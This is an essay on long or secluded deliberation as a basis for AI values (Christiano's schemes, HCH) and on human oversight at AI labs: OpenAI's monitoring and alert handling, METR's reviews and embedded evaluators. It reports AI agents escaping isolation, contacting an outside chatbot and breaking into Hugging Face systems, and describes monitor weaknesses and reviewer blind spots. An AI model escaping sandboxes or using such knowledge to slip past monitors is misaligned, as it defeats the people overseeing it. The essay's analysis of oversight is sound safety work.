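Some AI researchers have tried to turn a similar ideal into a goal for a machine. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI's values by describing a process that would work them out. Developers tell the AI to act on what some person would conclude under good conditions, instead of writing down what is good themselves. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a process precisely enough to serve as an AI's goal.

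In Christiano's construction, a real person sits in a closed room while researchers record everything that reaches her and everything she does in response. H is the simplest model of her that fits those records. Christiano then imagines H in an environment, T, that gives her a computer of unlimited power and as much time as she likes. H can use the computer to run simulations, study philosophy or create colleagues. In the end H produces a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

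The hope is that she works out what makes a world good, uses the computer to examine what the AI is doing, and picks the number accordingly. The AI would only have to reason about how this enormous calculation would probably come out, rather than run it, much as a friend can be sure that you would object to torture without waiting for you to finish a book on ethics.

Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, only the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, a shorter summary for other researchers, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal makes it easier to say what is wrong. He also suggested that because people facing a catastrophe have little time to think, they might concentrate on surviving and leave the hard philosophical questions to "someone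 on a more relaxed schedule".

The closed room attracted attention, and some people called the scheme "Paul-boxing". Christiano later explained in *What is paul-boxing?* that the room was never necessary and was just one way to obtain a model of a person. The more important idea was to ask what someone would do in a "favorable" environment. A real person would need to stay in the room only as long as the recording took, and the model would be used for the rest, so the proposal doesn't require the long confinement it seems to.

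### Many short deliberations, and a chain of trust

Christiano's later scheme, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), replaces one long deliberation with many short ones. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies.

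Suppose Hugh has one day to decide whether a medical AI may ever withhold bad news from a patient. He might ask one copy what patients say they want, another what happens to patients who learn the news later, and a third whether honesty allows exceptions. The third copy finds its question too large and splits it again. Eventually the questions are small enough to answer directly, and the copies pass their answers back up to Hugh.

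A reader asked how much a limited version could achieve if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten questions. If everyone used all ten questions, the tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years, but nobody would think for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that such a tree, slightly strengthened, could get from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity, though he said most people are less optimistic. The reader pointed out that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

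They disagree about whether hard problems divide into pieces that small. A mathematical proof might, since one person can use a result without knowing how another proved it. But a judgment about what makes a life go well may require one person to keep a lot in mind at once and think about the question for months.

Nobody could gather a billion Hughs, so a practical version would use a computer's predictions of what Hugh would say. The real Hugh might answer some questions to provide examples, and he could do this without being confined.

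A third version appears in the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano co-wrote. The report is mainly about how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. If developers could do that, they could ask the AI about possible futures in which it keeps people safe while they go on living and learning. A person today would choose which of those future people she trusts to judge on her behalf. That person could then choose someone later still, and so on. The last person's view of how things had gone would help determine how the AI should act now.

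Christiano says this version deals with two weaknesses of the 2012 version. An AI might be unable to reason about the earlier version's calculation because it was so abstract. The hypothetical people in that calculation would also live very strange lives, which might lead them to bad conclusions. Ideally, the people in the new chain would be indistinguishable from people who will really exist, and none of them would have to live in seclusion.

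That creates a different problem. Someone far along the chain may notice a mistake made long ago, but if she reports it, the AI will steer towards a different future and she will never exist. Christiano acknowledged that he did not know how to handle this.

| Scheme | Who deliberates | What a real person must do | Longest time for one deliberator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 formalization | A model of one person, perhaps with simulated company | Provide records for the model | No limit |
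| HCH | Many predicted copies of one person | Ask the question and perhaps provide examples | Set in advance, such as a day |
| Latent knowledge report | A chain of predicted future people | Choose whom to trust next | An ordinary life, or longer |
| Sealed residence | A real person | Everything | A year |

### Whose endorsement counts

One possible objection to secluded deliberation has three premises. First, the person's conclusion has authority only if her judgment remains one she would endorse. Second, long isolation may change her judgment in ways she would not endorse. Third, the scheme requires long isolation. If all three are true, developers have no good reason to give an AI her conclusion as its goal.

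The premise about endorsement needs to specify when she has to endorse the outcome. Before she enters the room, she might reject any conclusion that shocks her, which would make the deliberation pointless. After she comes out, she might approve of everything that happened to her, as a brainwashed prisoner might. It seems better to ask whether, before going in, she would accept the way her mind later changed. She would probably be happy to change it because she had learned a fact or found a flaw in an argument, but she would not want to change it because she was lonely or because agreeing was the quickest way out.

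Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, draws a similar distinction. Thinking for longer can solve more problems, but it can also change the thinker's values. He thinks a copy of himself told to think about morality for ten thousand years would be very likely to drift. He therefore wants people to settle as much as they can about values now and leave technical problems to their simulated successors. He argues that people today understand the pressures they are under but can only guess at those a simulated person would face.

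Others replied that the people inside could study these dangers themselves. They could quarantine part of their community, let it deliberate, and have the rest examine how it went wrong. Armstrong answered that they might notice a problem only after it had altered them. This seems right, but it also applies to people outside. Someone who settles her values this year does so under the influence of her friends, her employer and whatever she happened to read.

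The secluded person can also be given more or less authority. If the man in the sealed residence writes a report and a hundred people who stayed outside can criticize it, his year alone is less dangerous, because they can follow his reasons without having to trust his state of mind. In the 2012 scheme, the AI acts on the output directly, so the outcome depends entirely on the person who produced it.

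### What isolation might change

Long isolation could plausibly change a person's judgment, but the evidence for this is indirect. None of the polar, submarine or habitat studies tested whether people's moral views changed. Fading positive feelings, friction with outsiders or greater openness to persuasion could each skew a long deliberation, but nobody has shown that they do. Some change is also welcome, as it was for polar crews who came home feeling that they had grown.

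A reader of Christiano's summary worried that a person locked in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful, fall ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. The reader argued that the experience would feel exactly the same to a model of that person's brain.

A simulated person need not breathe thin air, lose sleep or miss the sun, which removes several of the likely causes of trouble in real crews. Boredom and loneliness are harder to remove. A simulation accurate enough to speak for a real person will presumably get lonely when she would. If the designers edit out its capacity for loneliness, they can no longer be sure that it reaches the conclusions she would.

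Christiano replied that, with unlimited computing power, one of the first things she would do is make herself an extremely pleasant place to work, rather than sit in a bare box. She would also create a community out of copies of herself or models of other people. This is a fairly good answer to the worry that she would be a resentful prisoner, but it also gives her far more ways to go astray. Readers suggested that she might get lost in pleasures and put off the question indefinitely, or that small early decisions might send the process in a different direction. Another reader thought it would be far too hard for one person to build a society of simulated people and keep both their values and her own from drifting.

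Christiano himself suggested that once the person in his proposal found herself with an infinitely powerful computer, she would realize that she was hypothetical and might start to care more about hypothetical people. One reader added that if her values have a large selfish component, she might tell the AI to favour simulated people like her over everybody outside.

Judging by the research on like-minded groups, models of people who disagree with her would probably be better company than copies. A community of copies would be about as like-minded as a group can be. At first they might polarize less than the Colorado groups, because each copy would have few arguments that the others hadn't already thought of. But once they had spent time on different questions, each would have something new to tell the rest, all of it from the same starting point. Rules and a moderator helped in Finland, but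 a copy acting as moderator might have the same blind spots as the others.

### Whether the deliberation has to be isolated

The premise that the scheme requires long isolation is the easiest to reject. It is true of the sealed residence, but the 2012 formalization lets the person deliberating arrange company, even though the deliberation may be very long. HCH does not require any individual to think for long, and the people in the chain of trust live ordinary lives. Designers who want to avoid isolation therefore have several options, though each has a drawback.

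They could keep every deliberation short, as in HCH, so that nobody has time to become resentful. But each copy has to rely on other copies' answers, with little time to check them. One reader worried that an answer could be so persuasive that everyone who received it would pass it on unchanged. Christiano agreed that HCH might allow bad solutions of this kind, and said he would not count on a method "magically" finding the good one.

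They could also reset the person. Suppose a simulated woman wakes each morning in the same state and reads her notes from the day before. She could not grow more bored from day to day, and she could carry over a grudge only if she wrote it down. But she would lose whatever understanding did not fit in the notes. And if she persuaded herself of something false on day 40, she would read her notes on day 41 and be persuaded again, without remembering why she had once doubted it.

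Developers could instead run many copies of the same woman separately and compare their answers. If a hundred copies reach forty different answers, the outcome depends heavily on chance, and developers should hesitate to act on any of them. If ninety-five agree, they may have found something true, or isolation may have pushed them all the same way, and running more copies cannot show which.

Changing the copies' conditions could show whether isolation affects their judgment. Half might work alone and half in company, or half might get regular news from outside. If the isolated copies kept reaching different conclusions from the others, isolation would be the cause. Researchers in Antarctica and Moscow have rarely had such a control group, and here everyone in both groups would also start out as the same person. The test would depend on a model good enough to react to isolation as the original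 person would. It would also put many simulated people through something they may not enjoy.

### From an hour to a thousand years

How much the existing research can contribute depends mainly on how long the deliberation lasts.

Spending an hour alone with a question is ordinary office work, and Orne and Scheibe's experiment gives little reason to worry about even four hours, if nobody makes it sound dangerous. The discussion groups showed that opinions can still change a lot in a few hours, but because of what people heard and who said it. For an hour's deliberation, the choice of reading material is likely to matter more than the isolation.

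The effect of a week alone is harder to judge. Someone who chose to spend a week alone in a comfortable room with books would face conditions between those of the HERA crews, who had company and a full schedule, and those of the soldiers in their dark cubicles, probably closer to the crews'. Developers could settle much of this question by asking a few dozen volunteers to judge difficult moral arguments before and after a week alone, and comparing them with others who spent the week at home.

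Mars-500 is the only direct comparison for 520 days of confinement. Its six men had one another's company, so a person alone might well do worse. Nobody asked the men a hard moral question at the start and again at the end, so there is some evidence about how people feel and behave over this length of time, but any claim about their considered judgment is an inference from it.

There is no evidence about isolation lasting a thousand subjective years, which is about 700 times as long as Mars-500 and eight times as long as the longest human life on record. Nobody knows whether a mind built for a few decades of memories would stay coherent for that long. A model that fits records of a woman's first week may also be a poor guide to what she would do in year 300.

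Small yearly risks add up over a thousand years. Suppose that each year there is a one in a thousand chance that her values go wrong in a way that she never notices or repairs. Over 520 days the chance is about 0.14%, so researchers studying six people for that long would almost certainly observe no cases. Over a thousand years it is 63%. If the yearly chance is one in ten thousand, the thousand-year chance is about 10%. No existing study could distinguish between those two yearly rates.

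The calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent. If she usually notices them, the extra centuries help, because she has more time to correct them. Probably the most important question about the 2012 scheme is whether people who deliberate for a very long time tend to correct their mistakes or drift further into error, and this cannot be settled from the research on crews.

HCH avoids some of this uncertainty because research on people who spend a day alone would apply to each person in its tree, even though the whole tree may contain three million years of thought. Researchers would need separate experiments to learn how errors spread from one copy to the next, and could start with real people who pass partial answers along a chain.

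### What seclusion protects

Despite these doubts, there are good reasons to give people who make such decisions some protection. Christiano's main argument is that competition favours people who can win a fight, ideas that spread easily, and whichever AI is available first, while deliberation should help people become who they want to be and adopt views they really believe. If the two are mixed, humanity may end up with the values that were most useful for winning.

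One remedy would be to pause the competition while everyone thinks. Christiano considers this difficult, since it would mean halting economic development as well as war. He prefers to separate deliberation from competition. Suppose two rivals, Alice and Bob, each have a trustworthy AI that earns money and guards against attack while they take as long as they need to work out what they want. They then tell their AIs how to use what they have gained. He imagines this taking ten years or more, perhaps as long as a generation, but is unsure that people would have that much time.

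Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has debated these questions with Christiano for years, doubts that people know how to deliberate well without competition. In Dai's account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them won wars or grew richer. Without that pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing. Much of what people say and think also helps them gain status or find allies. If AIs did the competing, it is unclear what would motivate people to reason carefully.

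Christiano partly agrees. He has called competition an important check on deliberation and the loss of it scary, though on balance he favours separating the two. Dai thought failures of deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed a reduction of 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. Neither offered much data. Christiano saw little sign in history of permanent backsliding, while Dai pointed to recent political arguments in which intelligent people had become impossible to reason with.

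Persuasion is a problem for both of them, because people need to talk to one another to think well, but any conversation is also a chance to manipulate someone. Complete seclusion prevents manipulation by removing conversation, which seems a serious loss. Christiano's argument supports a barrier against rivals and propaganda, and Alice can have that while living with her family and arguing with her neighbours. It doesn't support leaving the man in the sealed residence by himself. A jury shut away in a hotel still has twelve members in most serious cases, and it has heard arguments from both sides.

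If jurors cannot agree, the judge can declare a mistrial and the prosecution can start again with new jurors. A scheme for AI could similarly treat disagreement between separate deliberations as a reason to wait. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim straight for it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that nobody can yet see. Locking in the best guess of someone who has thought for a thousand years carries the same risk if people outside cannot check how she reached it.

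## Long, high-security oversight shifts at AI laboratories

Oversight is already everyday work at AI laboratories, unlike a year of sealed deliberation. No public evidence suggests that anyone does this work on long, isolated shifts like those on a submarine, and AI systems do most of the monitoring.

### What the laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its strongest models. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity for each token (a word or part of one) and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

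This rule favours caution because an undecided team has to stop the job. A tired team would do little harm by deciding slowly, but could do a lot by wrongly dismissing an alert. Stopping the job also interrupts colleagues' work, which gives the team a reason to prefer a harmless explanation for an alert.

Few alerts seem to reach a person. According to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), an earlier OpenAI monitor checked tens of millions of sessions by the company's coding agents over five months. It raised no alerts at the highest level and about 1,000 at a moderate level that required human review, many of them from deliberate tests. That averages six or seven a day, or at most about one for every 20,000 sessions. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, so the number may now be higher.

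The night reviewer reads everything an AI has done, which is a different job from the one OpenAI describes. A reviewer who saw only the AI monitor's alerts would have less to read, but she would never see a problem the monitor had missed.

When an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026, most of the delay in stopping it came after a person was involved. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the monitor detected the incident within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it stopped. The person may have needed time to understand what had happened, or had trouble stopping the job. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could halt a model's output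 within 35 seconds of an order. That removes one source of delay, but a person still has to decide to give the order.

20 September was a Sunday. In July, OpenAI models had escaped their isolation during a security test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. An internal service that the models were misusing failed on Saturday 4 July, a public holiday in the United States. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. Two random dates would both fall on a weekend about 8% of the time, so the weekend timing may be chance. Still, because AI agents run through weekends, it would be useful to know how many of their overseers work then too.

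Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers automated monitoring of the company's own use of its models, including checks after the fact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing unintended goals was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who relied on the public version could therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

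Laboratories say less about restrictions on their own staff. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, recommended keeping the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Strict protection of the weights does not by itself require a small or isolated review team, because a reviewer can read a record of what a model did without being able to copy the model.

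No laboratory appears to have published how many people review alerts, how long they work or what they may discuss at home. It is also unclear whether the people OpenAI pages at four in the morning are at their desks or asleep, in which case waking up would use part of the 30 minutes. *Effects of Sleep Inertia on Cognition* (Wertz, Ronda and colleagues, 2006) found that nine people did sums worse just after waking from a night's sleep than at any time in the next 26 hours, which they spent awake. The worst of the grogginess passed within about ten minutes.

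### The cryptography findings

In the December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two laboratories announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

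The National Security Agency, which handles codes and electronic surveillance for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarized in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The agency reportedly also asked them to leave further work to a small team coordinating with it. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

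There is good reason for the secrecy, since anyone who learned the methods might use them in an attack. But besides judging the mathematics, a small team may have to estimate how soon others will find the same weaknesses, decide whom to warn and consider whether "no immediate threat" is still true a month later. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned against assuming that discoveries will stay inside a few laboratories. The team could use advice on these questions from banks, software companies and academic cryptographers, but it cannot tell most of them what it knows.

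By contrast, Anthropic published another set of results in late November, in papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the new attack did not break the US standards, though it expected the attack to improve. Any cryptographer can read the papers and dispute that conclusion.

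The secret findings have also had some outside checking. After a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026). But it is easier to check a mathematical result than to check whether a plan for disclosing it is wise. Nothing public suggests that the people involved have judged badly or are isolated in any other way. The case shows how secrecy can narrow the range of advice, but it is not evidence that isolation harms thinking.

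### Which evidence carries over

The table lists features that oversight work might have, each with the closest evidence. "Well" means that the people studied did something similar under similar conditions, though the size of the effect could differ.

| Feature | Closest evidence | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Night shifts | Junior doctors, shift workers and memory tests at Antarctic stations | Well, if reviewers work nights |
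| Rare alerts | Airport screeners and laboratory search tasks | Fairly well for noticing problems, less well for interpreting them |
| Secrecy | Nuclear missile crews and surveys about private secrets | Poorly |
| Few colleagues | Antarctic crews and simulated space missions | Poorly |
| An AI as constant companion | People using automated aids; experiments on AI persuasion | Fairly well for overreliance, uncertainly for persuasion |

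The rating for few colleagues is low because laboratory staff go home each day and are not confined as a winter crew is. The crews' conflicts would be more relevant to a laboratory that housed a team on site for weeks, but no laboratory is known to do that.

Research on automated aids bears more directly on oversight. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. An automated aid warned them of most problems but sometimes failed to report one or gave a wrong instruction. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems the aid did not report and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Training about these errors made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at catching problems the aid had not reported.

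Unlike those aids, an AI can give the reviewer reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, though persuading the public is a different task from convincing a trained reviewer that a command is safe. Anthropic already has its own model, Claude, review the misalignment assessment, and includes that review in the *Risk Report*. Such a review may catch errors that people overlook, but it is less useful as an independent check if Claude and the models under assessment have the same blind spots.

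### Two reviewers who miss the same problems

Adding a second person helps only if that person catches what the first one misses. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of serious problems. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is:

0.2² + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%

Out of 100 serious problems, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent colleague would catch 16 of those, but a colleague who tends to miss the same problems as the first reviewer would catch only eight.

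Two reviewers who each miss 35% but err independently would both miss about 12% (0.35 × 0.35), roughly the same as the correlated pair. A less accurate reviewer who thinks differently from the first can therefore be a better second checker than a more accurate one who thinks the same way.

Shared isolation might make two overseers' errors more correlated. People on the same night shift may be sleepiest at the same time. If they can discuss the work only with each other, they may also settle on the same idea of normal behaviour, without hearing from an engineer who could correct it. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis on overseers. Results from pairs using automated aids suggest that relying on the same tool can produce shared errors even without isolation.

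Some problems are harder than others for everyone, so reviewers who have never met can still miss the same ones. Suppose every reviewer always catches the same two thirds of the problems and has a 60% chance of missing each of the others. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all problems, and any two both miss 12%, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between their misses. A correlation that high would therefore not show that isolation caused the shared misses.

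A laboratory could test the hypothesis by giving the same 200 planted problems to pairs who share a shift and pairs who don't. If sharing a shift raised the correlation between partners' misses from zero to 0.5, the number of problems both partners missed would rise from about eight to about 24. A smaller increase in the correlation would take more problems to detect.

### Safeguards and their security costs

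| Safeguard | Evidence that it improves judgment | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sleep | Strong for attention, moderate for judgment | More staff with access, to cover nights |
| Shorter shifts | Moderate, if workload does not rise | More staff with access and more handovers |
| Planted test cases | Moderate, mainly from airports | A leak would reveal what reviewers look for |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Moderate, from other kinds of inspection | Another organization holds the secrets |
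| Rotation | Mixed | Each person learns about more projects |
| Routes for dissent | Limited, mainly from group experiments | More people learn about sensitive incidents |
| Confidential counselling | Weak | A counsellor may hear secrets |

Protecting sleep is the best-supported measure. A laboratory could let anyone it pages at night start late the next day, or it could avoid night work by dividing the day between offices in different time zones. Ten at night in San Francisco is six in the morning in London for most of the year, so a reviewer in London could cover the San Francisco night shift as an early day shift. The laboratory would then have to secure a second site.

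Shorter shifts mean more handovers, and at each one someone may forget to mention a suspicious command. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, found that errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals taught junior doctors a standard way to hand over patients. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. In a laboratory, good handover notes would summarize its most sensitive problems, so they would need the same protection as the original records.

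Frequently changing people's hours is risky because it disrupts the body clock. Rotating partners while keeping hours fixed avoids that problem and could reduce shared errors if the hypothesis about isolation is right, but it may conflict with the security rule that people should learn only what their own work requires.

Planted cases give reviewers practice and show what they miss, but a reviewer who mostly sees fakes may assume that the next alert is another one. This could happen at OpenAI, where many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests. Laboratories should therefore require reviewers to treat every alert as real until someone confirms otherwise. They also have to keep the planted cases out of their training data, or future models might learn which behaviour attracts attention.

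Counselling may help a reviewer who cannot talk at home about an alarming record, but researchers do not appear to have tested whether it improves reviewers' decisions. Staff will probably avoid it if they think they could lose their access by admitting distress. A counsellor who has security clearance, does not report to the reviewer's managers, and breaks confidence only over a serious threat would reduce both that fear and the security risk of discussing the record.

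Routes for dissent have more support, though it is indirect. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave members of three-person groups different pieces of information about a choice. Groups whose members initially disagreed found the best option more often, even when nobody had favoured it at first. The experiment suggests that disagreement helps people share what they know, but it did not test a formal complaints procedure.

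日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose an incident publicly, and that an internal safety group decides when people disagree. This lets a worried reviewer propose disclosure without going through her manager. The company still makes the final decision, which is one reason to involve outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Several laboratories have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators use the company's offices and equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase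 of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first on-site assessors.

These arrangements are voluntary. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for independent examiners inside these companies and cites as a precedent the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons contractors' factories.

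Evaluators on site can see problems that never appear in a report and ask the engineers about them the same day. They also depend on the company's staff for information, eat lunch with them, and hear the company's reasoning far more often than anyone else's. Over time they may adopt the company's outlook without noticing, which regulators call capture.

In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, led a review of how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised large banks before the financial crisis. Staff described too much deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up inside the Fed. One thought that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. This evidence comes from interviews rather than measurements, but it suggests a risk for METR, which lacks the government authority the bank examiners had.

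In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access, and that the two organizations are too close. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees, ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

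METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Three weeks after the company announced the new arrangement, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is some evidence that METR doesn't just repeat what its host believes, though capture could take much longer than three weeks.

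Secrecy limits how well readers can judge such a disagreement. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outsiders have to take much of its reasoning on trust, and the evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

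The best evidence on keeping inspectors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment that changed this for a randomly selected group of factories. Auditors were randomly assigned to these factories, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

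An AI laboratory could adopt all three. A fund that no single company controls could pay the evaluators, someone other than the laboratory could choose them, and a separate team could recheck a sample of their work without seeing their conclusions. The recheck would add the most security risk, because more people would need access. Rechecking is especially important for METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff can compare the two companies, but if they overlook a kind of problem at one, they may also overlook it at the other.
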